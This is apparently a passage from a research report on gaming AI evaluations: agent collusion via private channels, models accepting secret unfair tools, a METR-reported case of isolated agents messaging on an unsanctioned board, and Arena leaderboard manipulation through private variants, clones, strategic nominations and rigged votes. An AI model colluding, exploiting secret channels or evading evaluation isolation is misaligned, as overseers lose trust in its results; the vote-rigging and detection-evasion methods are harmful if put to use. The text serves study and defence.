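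Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, gave groups of agents a shared task, such as assigning software jobs or moving patients between hospitals. Two agents in each group also had a private channel. The researchers measured whether this pair did better than the other agents, compared with runs in which everyone used a single public channel. They also had a language model rate the private messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

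| | Models whose pair gained an advantage | Models whose messages rated at least one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with no instruction to collude | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Agents told to maximise the pair's joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues take the first row as a sign that most models tend to collude without any prompting. The count alone is weak support for this. If the channel had no effect, each model would still have about an even chance of landing above its control runs, and 11 or more out of 19 would do so about one time in three. The second row is much stronger evidence, because a count of 15 or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, but there the agents were following instructions. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate. In their example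 message from the uninstructed runs, an agent does what a good colleague would do, saying which job it is taking and suggesting that the two avoid duplicating work.

They also found agents that used their messages to plan collusion but then chose actions that didn't serve the plan. An organiser who reads only the messages may therefore see collusion that doesn't affect the results, while one who looks only at the results can miss a failed attempt.

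Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would accept an unfair advantage. They offered twelve models either a secret channel to one other player or secret strategic hints, and said that the tool was unfair to the others. Ten of the twelve accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the offer did not mention unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, and Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0% and 16%.

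Zeng and Rudzicz tested the tools in games played by four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In one game, four players lay cards face down and make claims about them, which the next player can challenge. Once two players had a secret channel, they challenged claims 31% of the time instead of 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. Nearly three quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other.

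This comes close to joint low effort, since each partner stops doing something that would hurt the other. But the partners gained at the expense of the two players outside the alliance, as when two entrants fix a match. If a whole pool eases off together, there is no one left in the pool to take points from. The game also gave points directly to the models, whereas the benefits of a leaderboard go to the developer. And the researchers supplied the channel, which a model in an ordinary test would have to find for itself.

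Researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents weren't trying to keep their scores down, and METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Still, an organiser can't assume that entrants tested at the same time are unable to communicate. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion, but an organiser has to know that a channel exists before auditing it. Testing entrants one at a time, with no storage that a later one can read, avoids the problem but makes the evaluation slower.

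## Extra entries and private tests on leaderboards built from user votes

A developer that can enter the same contest several times can gain an advantage without a partner, because each extra entry gives it another chance of a lucky score. On a leaderboard built from user votes, it can enter all its models openly, or test them privately and publish only the one that does best. Researchers have documented large-scale private testing, but they and the leaderboard's operator disagree about how much it helps.

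### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a university project, and later went by the name LMArena. Visitors vote for one of two anonymous answers or declare a tie. Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every entrant a strength β and assumes that

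probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi)).

A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A won 60 of 100 votes against B, B won 60 of 100 against C, and nobody compared A with C. The odds of A beating B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so their strengths differ by ln 1.5, about 0.41. B leads C by the same amount, so A leads C by about 0.81, which gives A a 69% chance of winning a vote against C.

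Arena converts these strengths into scores that resemble Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so A would lead B by 70 points. Gaps near the top are much smaller. When Hays and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2026, the first-ranked model won 58% of its votes against the twentieth, a lead of about 56 points. That is about 3 points per place, so an error of 10 points can move a model about three places. Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score, but at the time it did not allow ties in rank, so even a lead well within the margin of error gave a model a higher rank.

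The inference about A and C holds only if conditions stay the same. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which four models competed on two kinds of task and the mix of tasks changed halfway through. Removing one model before the change altered the final order, because its old results still counted but it had no new ones. The paper also found that 205 of Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

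### The best of many noisy scores

If a developer tests several equally good variants of a model and publishes the highest score, that score tends to be too high, and more so with more variants. A single score has an even chance of falling below the model's true level, but the chance that ten independent scores all fall below it is only about one in a thousand.

The gain in points depends on how noisy each score is. If a model's opponents are about as strong as it is and their scores are accurate, the standard deviation of its score is roughly 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000. The table shows the average gain if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

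| Variants tested | Average gain in standard deviations | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

At 3 points a place, 22 points would be worth about seven places.

In practice, variants also differ in quality, so choosing the highest score partly selects for a better model. Suppose the true strengths of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the noise. The best score will be about 31 points above the variants' average, and about half of that gap will reflect real differences in strength. This makes private testing hard for outsiders to judge, since the same test helps a developer find its best model and exaggerates how good that model is.

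New votes reduce the exaggeration. If luck contributed 22 points after 1,000 votes and the operator adds another 1,000 to the same total, the expected excess falls to 11 points. After 9,000 more, it is about 2 points. If the operator discards the private votes and starts again, the expected excess drops to zero immediately, although the new score will be noisy until enough votes come in.

### Private tests before the release of Llama 4

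Singh and colleagues combined published voting data with records that Arena had shared with developers, covering about 2 million comparisons. Because none of this data revealed private tests, they also ran a program on the site between January and March 2025 that collected 5,864 comparisons and asked the models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the program should not have affected the rankings.

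"The Leaderboard Illusion" used models' answers about who built them to attribute 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories. The attributions are approximate, because a model can be wrong about who built it, and the paper couldn't identify the developers of another 14 variants. Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models, so its figure probably isn't typical of quieter periods.

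The count shows that Meta had plenty of opportunity to pick a lucky score, but Singh and colleagues couldn't measure how much it gained because they couldn't see the private scores. In March 2025, they ran their own test by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them.

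The confidence intervals extended about 20 points either side of each score. If these were 95% intervals, as is usual, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart more than a quarter of the time. The result is therefore statistically unremarkable, but it shows that ordinary noise can change a model's rank. Publishing only the better of two such scores would gain a developer about 6 points on average.

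They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Nine other models ranked between them. A 38-point gap would be rare between equally good models, so users probably did prefer one version. A developer that could test only one version might have chosen the lower-scoring one.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard with the companies they criticise. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check their interpretation of the data closely, but it matters less for their count of private variants, because they published the variants' code names.

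### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepted some of the recommendations but disputed most of the main claims.

| Claim by Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few favoured developers test many variants privately | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows |
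| Private testing can add about 100 points to a score | The simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks as new votes arrive |
| Identical copies can get notably different scores | The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise |
| Open-source models received under 9% of the data | This leaves out open-weight models such as Llama; all open models together account for 40.9% |
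| Training on Arena's data can improve performance by 112% | The test used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, not votes on Arena |

LMArena has the better case on the size of the gain. The rough calculation above gives 14 points for the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes, close to LMArena's figure of 11. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent estimates, about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 points for 20. The first would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second about 27. Noise alone could not produce either spread after a few thousand votes, so the variants would have to differ a lot in quality, and then much of the gain would be real.

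But a gain of 11 points isn't negligible when the top 20 models are about 3 points apart. LMArena's claim that the gain soon disappears depends on how many new votes a model receives after its release. A developer probably gets most of its publicity at launch, when the score still depends heavily on the private votes.

The disagreement about access is partly about what counts as equal treatment. LMArena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Some of those nine were part of Singh and colleagues' experiment. Even when all developers have the same permission to test, large companies can use it far more because they have more variants to test. LMArena acknowledged that larger laboratories submit more models.

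The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, whose training data and code are also public. Their two figures, 29.7% and 8.9%, add up to nearly the share that LMArena reports. LMArena also says it shows the best models more often, whoever built them, to improve the experience for users. That may be good for users, but it gives the leading developers more data, which they can use to tune their models for Arena.

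In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard turned out to be one that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena was updating its own policies. It also added the publicly available version of the model to the site.

### What Arena allows now

Arena still lets developers test several variants of a model before release if Arena has the capacity. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, each variant appears under an anonymous label until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. Arena shares the results privately with the developer and then removes the variant from the site. The current version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

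If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes. This rule is broader than the one LMArena promised in 2025, which applied only if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. However, LMArena had promised to wait for 2,000 new votes, and the current rules give no number. They also don't specify whether the private votes still count.

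Arena is stricter about which model it lists. A developer that wants a leaderboard score just before a public release must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. It also requires continued access to a listed model for at least 30 days. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the result.

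These rules address the problem with Maverick, but not the selection of the best private score. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant, including private ones, and limit each developer to about three private variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Publishing every score would let readers see that a model was the best of 27 variants and discount its lead. It would also reveal unfinished products to competitors, so developers might test less on Arena and learn less about what users want.

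### When an extra public copy pays

Banning private tests wouldn't remove the advantage of having many entries, because a developer can also gain from copies it lists openly. Hays and colleagues prove this assuming that voters are honest and choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the flaw doesn't depend on strategic votes or a poor choice of statistical model.

In their model, a developer cares about topping both the overall leaderboard and narrower ones, since some users may look only at open-weight models or only at models below a certain price. The developer divides a total weight of 1 among these leaderboards, and its payoff is the combined weight of those it tops. For example, if it gives the overall leaderboard 0.6, the open-weight one 0.3 and the low-price one 0.1, topping only the last two is worth 0.4. This explains why OpenAI entered open-weight models in 2025 that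 were clearly weaker than its best ones. As a simplification, the model gives no value to second place.

One of the two effects of adding a clone is an extra chance of a lucky score, which Hays and colleagues call the lottery-ticket effect. Suppose ten developers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer instead enters its model five times, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. Its chance approaches 100% as it adds more copies.

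The other is the new-competitor effect. When a clone joins, Arena collects votes between it and the existing models, and these votes shift every model's score. A rival moves up or down depending on how well it happens to do against the clone. This can help or hurt the clone's developer, but the effect becomes small when there are many models and votes.

Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, a developer benefits from adding another copy of a model if, on leaderboards that matter to the developer, the model has a real chance of coming first and there is a real chance that none of the developer's models does. Copying doesn't help if the model has no hope of winning or is sure to win. If the leaderboards that meet both conditions have a combined weight of ε and both chances are at least δ on each, the lottery-ticket effect is worth at least εδ². With a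 weight of 0.5 and chances of at least 20%, this lower bound is 0.02, or 2% of the greatest possible payoff.

To estimate the effect in practice, they took the scores on Arena's largest leaderboards on 1 January 2026 and treated them as the models' true strengths. They then simulated votes with between one and five extra copies of each model and recorded the best place any copy reached. On the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, one extra copy raised some models by about eight places on average. The gains were much smaller on the general text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair.

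The largest gains went to models with many close rivals, because a few points could move them up several places. The very best models gained little, since a model that is always in the top three, for instance, can rise by at most two places. The simulations therefore don't directly measure the payoff in the theorem, which depends on coming first. A rise from 60th place to 52nd matters to a developer only if the model overtakes the leader of some smaller group, or if users care more about overall rank than the theorem assumes.

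### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a fix called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models, and the operator calculates Bradley-Terry scores as usual. The operator then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. If a developer ranks its models P, Q, R and they score 1,230, 1,200 and 1,215, P and Q keep their scores and R drops to 1,200.

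An example shows why this removes the benefit of entering a clone. Suppose a model scores either 1,210 or 1,190, with equal probability, and its only serious rival scores 1,195. With one entry, the developer comes first half the time. Now suppose the developer enters two copies and has to rank one above the other.

| Score of the copy ranked first | Score of the copy ranked second | Developer's best score now | Developer's best score under You-Rank-We-Rank |
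|---|---|---|---|
| 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,210 |
| 1,210 | 1,190 | 1,210 | 1,210 |
| 1,190 | 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,190 |
| 1,190 | 1,190 | 1,190 | 1,190 |

Under the current method, the developer beats its rival in three of the four equally likely cases. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, it does so in only two, the same as with one entry. The developer can't know which of the identical copies will be lucky, and the second can never finish above the first. The operator doesn't need to identify clones, which would be difficult without access to the models' internal workings.

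The protection is approximate, because a clone still affects other models through the new-competitor effect. Hays and colleagues bound a developer's gain by a constant divided by √s, where s is the number of votes per pair, so going from 25 votes per pair to 100 halves the limit. The lemma behind this result also has a term that shrinks only as the number of models grows, so the guarantee is weaker for a small leaderboard, however many votes it collects. In their simulations, the average gain was close to zero, though some models still rose by up to about two places.

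The method can also make the leaderboard more accurate. If developers rank their models correctly, the correction never increases the largest error among the models' scores. But it can increase smaller errors because it only lowers scores. Suppose two models should score 1,220 and 1,200 but score 1,190 and 1,200. The correction lowers the second to 1,190, which introduces a 10-point error. In the simulations, the overall order was still closer to the true one than under the current method, and it usually stayed closer when developers misranked their models.

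### Why a developer might misreport

A developer that knows the right order of its models may still have a reason to report a different order. Suppose it has a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, and a slightly weaker open-weight model. Neither can win the overall leaderboard, but the open-weight model could top the open-weight category if it scores more than 1,200. The closed model is equally likely to score 1,215 or 1,195, and the open-weight model is equally likely to score 1,210 or 1,190.

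If the developer honestly ranks the closed model first, the open-weight model tops its category only when both models are lucky, which happens 25% of the time. Otherwise, either its own score is too low or the closed model's bad luck lowers it. If the developer ranks the open-weight model first, it wins its category half the time. The false report may lower the closed model's score, but the developer loses nothing because the closed model had no chance of winning. But users who compare the two models may be misled about which is better.

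With enough votes, this incentive becomes negligible, because the closed model's score is very unlikely to fall below the open-weight model's by chance. But You-Rank-We-Rank is also least needed then. Hays and colleagues therefore propose a version that makes the corrections separately within each leaderboard. The closed model then has no influence on the open-weight category, and a developer that enters each model once can't gain by misreporting, however many votes there are. But two leaderboards may list the same two models in opposite orders, which could confuse users.

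Another version corrects scores only when the models' confidence intervals overlap. This helps when a developer doesn't know which of its models is better, because the operator ignores the developer's ranking if votes clearly show it is wrong. Private tests could also help developers rank their models, and Hays and colleagues see no harm in this if the operator doesn't reuse the private votes in the public score.

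A more serious gap is that models join a real leaderboard one at a time. In the example with two copies, a developer could enter one copy, wait for its score, and, if it was unlucky, enter another and rank it above the first. Each new copy has an independent 50% chance of beating the rival, so after three attempts the developer has an 87.5% chance of having beaten it at least once. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work. The method also misses a clone entered under another company's name, as does a limit of one entry per developer.

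### Authors who rank their own papers

Researchers have already tried a similar idea in academic peer review. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where Hays and colleagues presented their work in 2026, receives far more papers than its reviewers can judge precisely, and each paper typically gets three to five scores. In 2023, the organisers asked authors who had submitted several papers to rank their own submissions, and researchers tested whether the rankings could make the scores more accurate.

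They used the Isotonic Mechanism, which adjusts the scores to fit the author's ranking while changing them as little as possible. If an author ranks paper A above paper B, but A scores 5 and B scores 7, both get 6. You-Rank-We-Rank would give both 5. Averaging wouldn't work against clones. In the third row of the table above, it would give both copies 1,200, which beats the rival's 1,195, so the second copy would still raise the developer's chance from 50% to 75%.

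In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the adjustment reduced the average squared error of the scores from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers. For the two authors who had ranked 17 papers, the error fell from 2.16 to 1.00. Critics objected that the adjustment favours prolific researchers. Su and colleagues then divided long lists into topics and adjusted each topic separately, which narrowed the difference and still cut the error by about 21% overall. Only 24.3% of authors had submitted more than one paper, but 77.0% of papers had at least one such author.

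The 2023 rankings had no consequences for the authors, so the experiment can't show how people would rank their papers if acceptance depended on the rankings. An author may want as many acceptances as possible, or may favour a paper by a student who is about to graduate. Suppose a conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6, and an author's two papers score 8 and 5. An honest ranking gets only the stronger paper accepted. If the author ranks the weaker paper first, averaging gives both 6.5, and both get in. This would fail under You-Rank-We-Rank, because both papers would get 5.

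Su and colleagues mainly want to use the adjusted scores to show the people overseeing the reviews which papers need a closer look, not to accept or reject papers automatically. That weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. In 2026, however, ICML began a randomised experiment in which the adjusted scores play a part in decisions. In May, the researchers expected to report results later that year. Two of them held senior posts at the conference, so they are helping to run the trial of their own method. They also discuss the risk that authors might use AI to write extra papers with little effort so that they have more to rank.

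## Rankings changed by added rivals, strategic votes and judges who also compete

A developer that enters copies of its own model gains mainly from luck, so more votes reduce its advantage. But adding a model can change the order of the others even when everyone votes honestly and there are enough votes to remove all noise. The Borda count, a method for combining voters' rankings, shows how this happens.

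### How a third model reverses the order of two others

Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the entrants, and an entrant gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer model A to model B, so A wins by 60 points to 40. Then model C joins. The 60 users rank the models A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. B now wins with 140 points to A's 120 and C's 40, although no user has changed their preference between A and B.

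| Model | Points from the 60 users | Points from the 40 users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The 60 users put C last, so each of them gives A and B one extra point. The other 40 put C between B and A, so they give the extra point only to B. A Condorcet-consistent rule would still choose A, because 60% of users prefer it to either rival.

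Leaderboard visitors vote on pairs instead of ranking every model, but the Bradley-Terry model fitted to their votes has a similar weakness. Its fitted strengths make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair gets the same number of votes, this ranks the models by average win rate, which is the Borda count on another scale. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves a version of this result for the way developers train models on human comparisons.

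In the example, A wins 60% of its votes against each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. On the usual Elo scale, A leads B by 70 points before C joins and trails B by 53 points afterwards.

Real leaderboards collect more votes on some pairs than on others, so their rankings match the Borda count only approximately. The reversal also depends on users' tastes differing in a way that one score per model can't describe. If every vote followed a single Bradley-Terry model, with enough votes the gap between A and B would be the same whichever other models were in the pool.

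### An exact copy can do the same

Procaccia and colleagues give an example in which the added entrant is a clone. The example is about training AI models, but they note that the things compared can themselves be models. 40% of users prefer A, then B, then C; 30% prefer C, then A, then B; and 30% prefer B, then C, then A. Users sometimes vote against their own preference. Overall, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64%, and C beats A 55%.

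| Model | Average win rate | Average win rate after a copy of C joins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 54.5% | 51.3% |
| B | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| C | 45.5% | 47.0% |

The copy makes B's good result and A's bad result against C count twice, so B takes first place. More votes wouldn't change this ranking, because these are already the true win rates. C still ranks below both, so its developer gains nothing from B overtaking A unless it also owns B.

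An organiser could merge the votes of identical models, but this would miss a slightly altered copy. Procaccia and colleagues instead weight each alternative by the share of all possible alternatives that are more like it than like any other in the pool. An exact copy of C would split C's weight with it, and A would stay first. A near-copy still has a small effect. In one of their illustrations, an alternative has 37.5% of the weight alone and 42% together with a near-copy.

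They tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by the model GPT-4o-mini, which also played three kinds of reader with different interests in food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the scores under the weighted one. They built this case to show the problem and say it doesn't indicate how common it is. To use the weighted method, a leaderboard would need a way to measure how alike two models are, and a developer might try to disguise a copy.

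### Adding helpful rivals to Arena's records

Strategic nomination means entering a model because of its effect on the others. To measure how far this could raise a model's rank, Fleisig and colleagues used a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they found the rival whose presence helped it most, then added as many as ten copies of that rival with the same results as the original. One model rose from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.7. As in Hays and colleagues' simulations, models with many close rivals were among the easiest to move.

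Related models on a leaderboard may change other models' rankings without anyone intending it. Fleisig and colleagues compared rankings with and without a whole family of related models and found that the family's presence moved some other models by up to four places. Claude 3 Sonnet ranked two places higher because of the other Claude models in the pool. Removing a family also removes many votes, and removing the same number of votes at random accounted for some but not all of these shifts.

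Their proposed defence gives less weight to the lower part of the ranking. Under the harmonic version of the Borda count, a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second gets 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. In the first example, A would have 73.3 points and B 70, so A would keep first place when C joined. B would tie with A if a copy of C also joined, and would lead if a second copy did.

Leaderboard users don't provide full rankings, so Fleisig and colleagues weighted the votes by each model's place in a ranking of head-to-head results. Applying three quarters of the full weighting worked best, cutting the largest gain from 15 places to 8. The average gain still rose slightly, to 2.8 places, but the full weighting raised it to 4.4. The three-quarter weighting also changed the original order of about 3% of all pairs of models.

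According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, strategic voting and strategic nomination both occur and work in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections. People have tried both in Nauru, which uses the harmonic version, but with much less success.

### Ratings that ignore copies

A rating method is clone-invariant if adding an exact copy of an entrant leaves every existing rating unchanged and gives the copy the same rating as the original. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) achieves this by treating the evaluation as a game.

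In a simple version, two players each pick a model, and a player's payoff is the share of votes its model wins against the other's, minus the share it loses. The players are in equilibrium when neither can do better on average by switching to always picking one model. A model's rating is the change in payoff for a player who leaves the equilibrium and always picks that model, so the best possible rating is 0.

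In the Borda example, both players pick A. Switching to B or C would mean losing 60–40, so A is rated 0 and the other two −0.2. A copy of C would also lose 60–40 to A, so adding it doesn't change these ratings. But because only results against A count, B and C are tied even though every user prefers B to C. A buyer who can't afford A couldn't use these ratings to choose between them.

In the example with three groups of users, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The equilibrium mixes all three, and each is rated 0. Adding a copy of C doesn't change these ratings, but before C itself joined, A would have been ahead of B. Clone invariance therefore prevents copies from changing a rating, but a distinct new rival can still change it.

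Earlier clone-invariant ratings worked only for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. More complicated games can have several equilibria that lead to different ratings. Marris and colleagues get a single set of ratings by choosing the equilibrium that players would lose most by leaving. The game can then include a third player, who picks the task and gains when the other two players' models get very different results on it. Tasks that all models do equally well then have little influence, and adding a duplicate task doesn't change the ratings.

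They applied this to results from August 2024 on LiveBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks. Four models tied for first place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each was strong on a different task, for example Gemini on summarising and Claude on generating code. A tie describes such results fairly, but buyers still have to decide which tasks matter to them.

The method needs every model's result on every task, so Marris and colleagues couldn't use Arena's data, in which each prompt has answers from only two models. The guarantee also assumes that a copy gets exactly the same results as the original. Their results will differ on a noisy leaderboard, so a developer could probably still benefit from a copy that scores well by chance.

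### Votes cast to move a model

Voters can exploit the same weakness. In the Borda example with three models, if 21 of A's 60 supporters falsely ranked C above B, B would drop from 140 points to 119, one fewer than A, and A would return to first place. On a leaderboard, a vote for C over B likewise lowers B's score and can help A, even though A isn't in the comparison.

To measure how false votes affect rankings, Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 of them, about a tenth of their dataset, to copies of Arena's records. This raised some models by as many as 20 places. With 10,000 false votes, 23 of the 55 models could rise more than ten places. A rise of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000.

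In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) added 20,000 votes to a set of about 1.7 million votes on 129 models, an increase of little more than 1%. When they added votes only in comparisons that included the chosen model, it rose about four places on average. When they chose votes in every comparison to help it, it rose about ten places, and it still rose at least five when it never appeared in the new comparisons.

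These figures assume that the manipulator always knows which models wrote the answers. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, Min and colleagues used software to identify the models from their answers, and the average gain was three to five places.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed for a given rise on a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes already collected. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so a tenth would be over 500,000. Its code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the dataset the study used.

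### What rigging would cost

A manipulator must request many more comparisons than they cast false votes, because the chosen model appears in few of them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) simulates a manipulator who votes only when the chosen model seems to be one of the two being compared. It counts every comparison the manipulator requests as an interaction, including those without a vote.

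| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

They estimated that this would cost about $440 on a leaderboard with no defences, mostly for building software that recognises the model. Arena has always had some defences, so the figure doesn't apply to it. If an organiser ignored votes on repeated prompts, each interaction would cost about $2.20, because the manipulator would have to prepare the software for a new prompt each time. Rising from fifth to first would then cost about $450,000, and rising from 129th to 125th about $53,000.

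For a large developer, $450,000 might be a small price for first place. This defence is also weaker against a developer promoting its own model, which it can recognise more easily than an outsider can. In early 2025, Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. Huang and colleagues worked with Arena on its defences. These already included bot detection and limits on how often a user can vote, and logins were planned.

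An organiser can also look for suspicious voters or votes, but each method has a weakness:

- Huang and colleagues tested whether a user's votes differ from those of ordinary users. A manipulator can avoid detection by following the public ranking in every comparison that doesn't include the chosen model. They therefore suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies them stands out, but this makes the leaderboard less accurate for everyone.
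- Min and colleagues tried discarding unlikely results, such as a loss by a model with more than a 70% chance of winning. This cut the largest gain from about ten places to seven. It would also discard honest votes. A model that really wins 75% of its votes against a rival would appear to win all of them.

Checking for dishonest votes doesn't help if the votes are honest but the prompts are atypical. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic prompting. They added up to 10,000 votes in whichever language suited a model best, and some models rose by as many as 15 places. Reka Core, for instance, went from 33rd to 18th with extra votes in Hungarian. Adding votes on prompts grouped by features such as creativity or mathematics, which would be harder to notice, moved models by up to 14 places. Combining this method with strategic nomination raised one model by 45 places.

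Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that extra prompts in one group don't add to its influence. But if each of the roughly 40 languages in the data were a group, Hungarian would count as much as English, and a few votes could decide the result in a rare language. An organiser could instead fix each language's weight in advance, based on how much people use it.

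### When the judges are also entrants

Models often grade other models' answers because this costs less than asking people. A judge that is also being ranked can improve its own rank by marking down its rivals. Forbidding models to vote for themselves doesn't prevent this. Suppose A and B have five votes each, and one of B's comes from A. If A withholds that vote, A wins by five votes to four.

In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) studied this problem for groups that choose a subset of their own members, such as a committee or a list of trusted websites. Each member may vote for any number of others and cares only about being chosen. A rule is strategyproof here if no member's votes can affect its own chance of being chosen.

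No deterministic rule can be strategyproof and also guarantee any fixed share of the highest possible vote count. Suppose there is one place, A and B vote for each other, and nobody else votes. The rule has to choose A or B, since anyone else would have no votes. Say it chooses A. If B then withdraws its vote for A, the rule still can't choose B, because under a strategyproof rule a member's vote can't affect its own chance of being chosen. Yet B is now the only member who has received a vote. Alon and colleagues prove the same result for any number of places smaller than the number of members.

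The organiser can avoid this problem by tossing a coin to make each entrant either a judge or a candidate, then choosing the candidate with the most votes from the judges. Judges can't win, so they gain nothing by voting dishonestly.

The chosen entrant has, on average, at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular one. Suppose the most popular entrant, W, has 12 votes from the whole pool. W is a candidate half the time. When it is, each of its 12 supporters has an even chance of being a judge, so on average six of its votes count. The winner then has at least as many votes from the judges as W. Over all cases, the winner therefore averages at least ½ × 6 = 3 votes, a quarter of W's 12.

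The result is usually better than this, because the winner may also have votes from other candidates, which the organiser didn't count. But if there is only one vote in the pool, it counts only when the voter is a judge and the recipient is a candidate, which happens a quarter of the time. No strategyproof rule for choosing one winner can guarantee a winner with more than half the highest vote count.

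With more places to fill, the organiser can use more groups and choose the top few from each, counting only votes from the other groups. With ten groups, about 90% of an entrant's votes count on average. As the number of places grows, the guarantee approaches the full vote count.

Applying this method to AI models is an inference. The method suits a contest with a few prizes better than a leaderboard, because the models that judge are not ranked. The organiser could swap the two halves and run the vote again, but that would produce two separate lists. If the organiser merged them by score, each model could move up by grading the other half harshly.

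The split also doesn't stop allies from helping each other, since a judge can vote for a candidate from the same developer. Alon and colleagues prove that if a rule has to withstand groups of any size, it can hardly do better than choosing at random. An organiser that knows who owns each model could toss one coin per developer and put all of that developer's models in the same half. The guarantee would then be a quarter of the most votes any entrant has from other developers' models. Secret alliances would still be possible.

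A model may also favour answers like its own without voting strategically. Random splitting stops it from voting for itself, but not for a candidate that writes in a similar way. Min and colleagues cite research suggesting that an answer's length and position can influence models acting as judges. An organiser could have people judge the same answers as the model. If the model prefers its own answers 60% of the time and people prefer them 50% of the time, the gap is a reason to suspect favouritism. But the gap may instead reflect a preference that people don't share, such as one for longer answers, so the organiser should also check whether the model favours similar answers from unrelated models just as much.

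## Tuning for the benchmark, and tuning every model before the test

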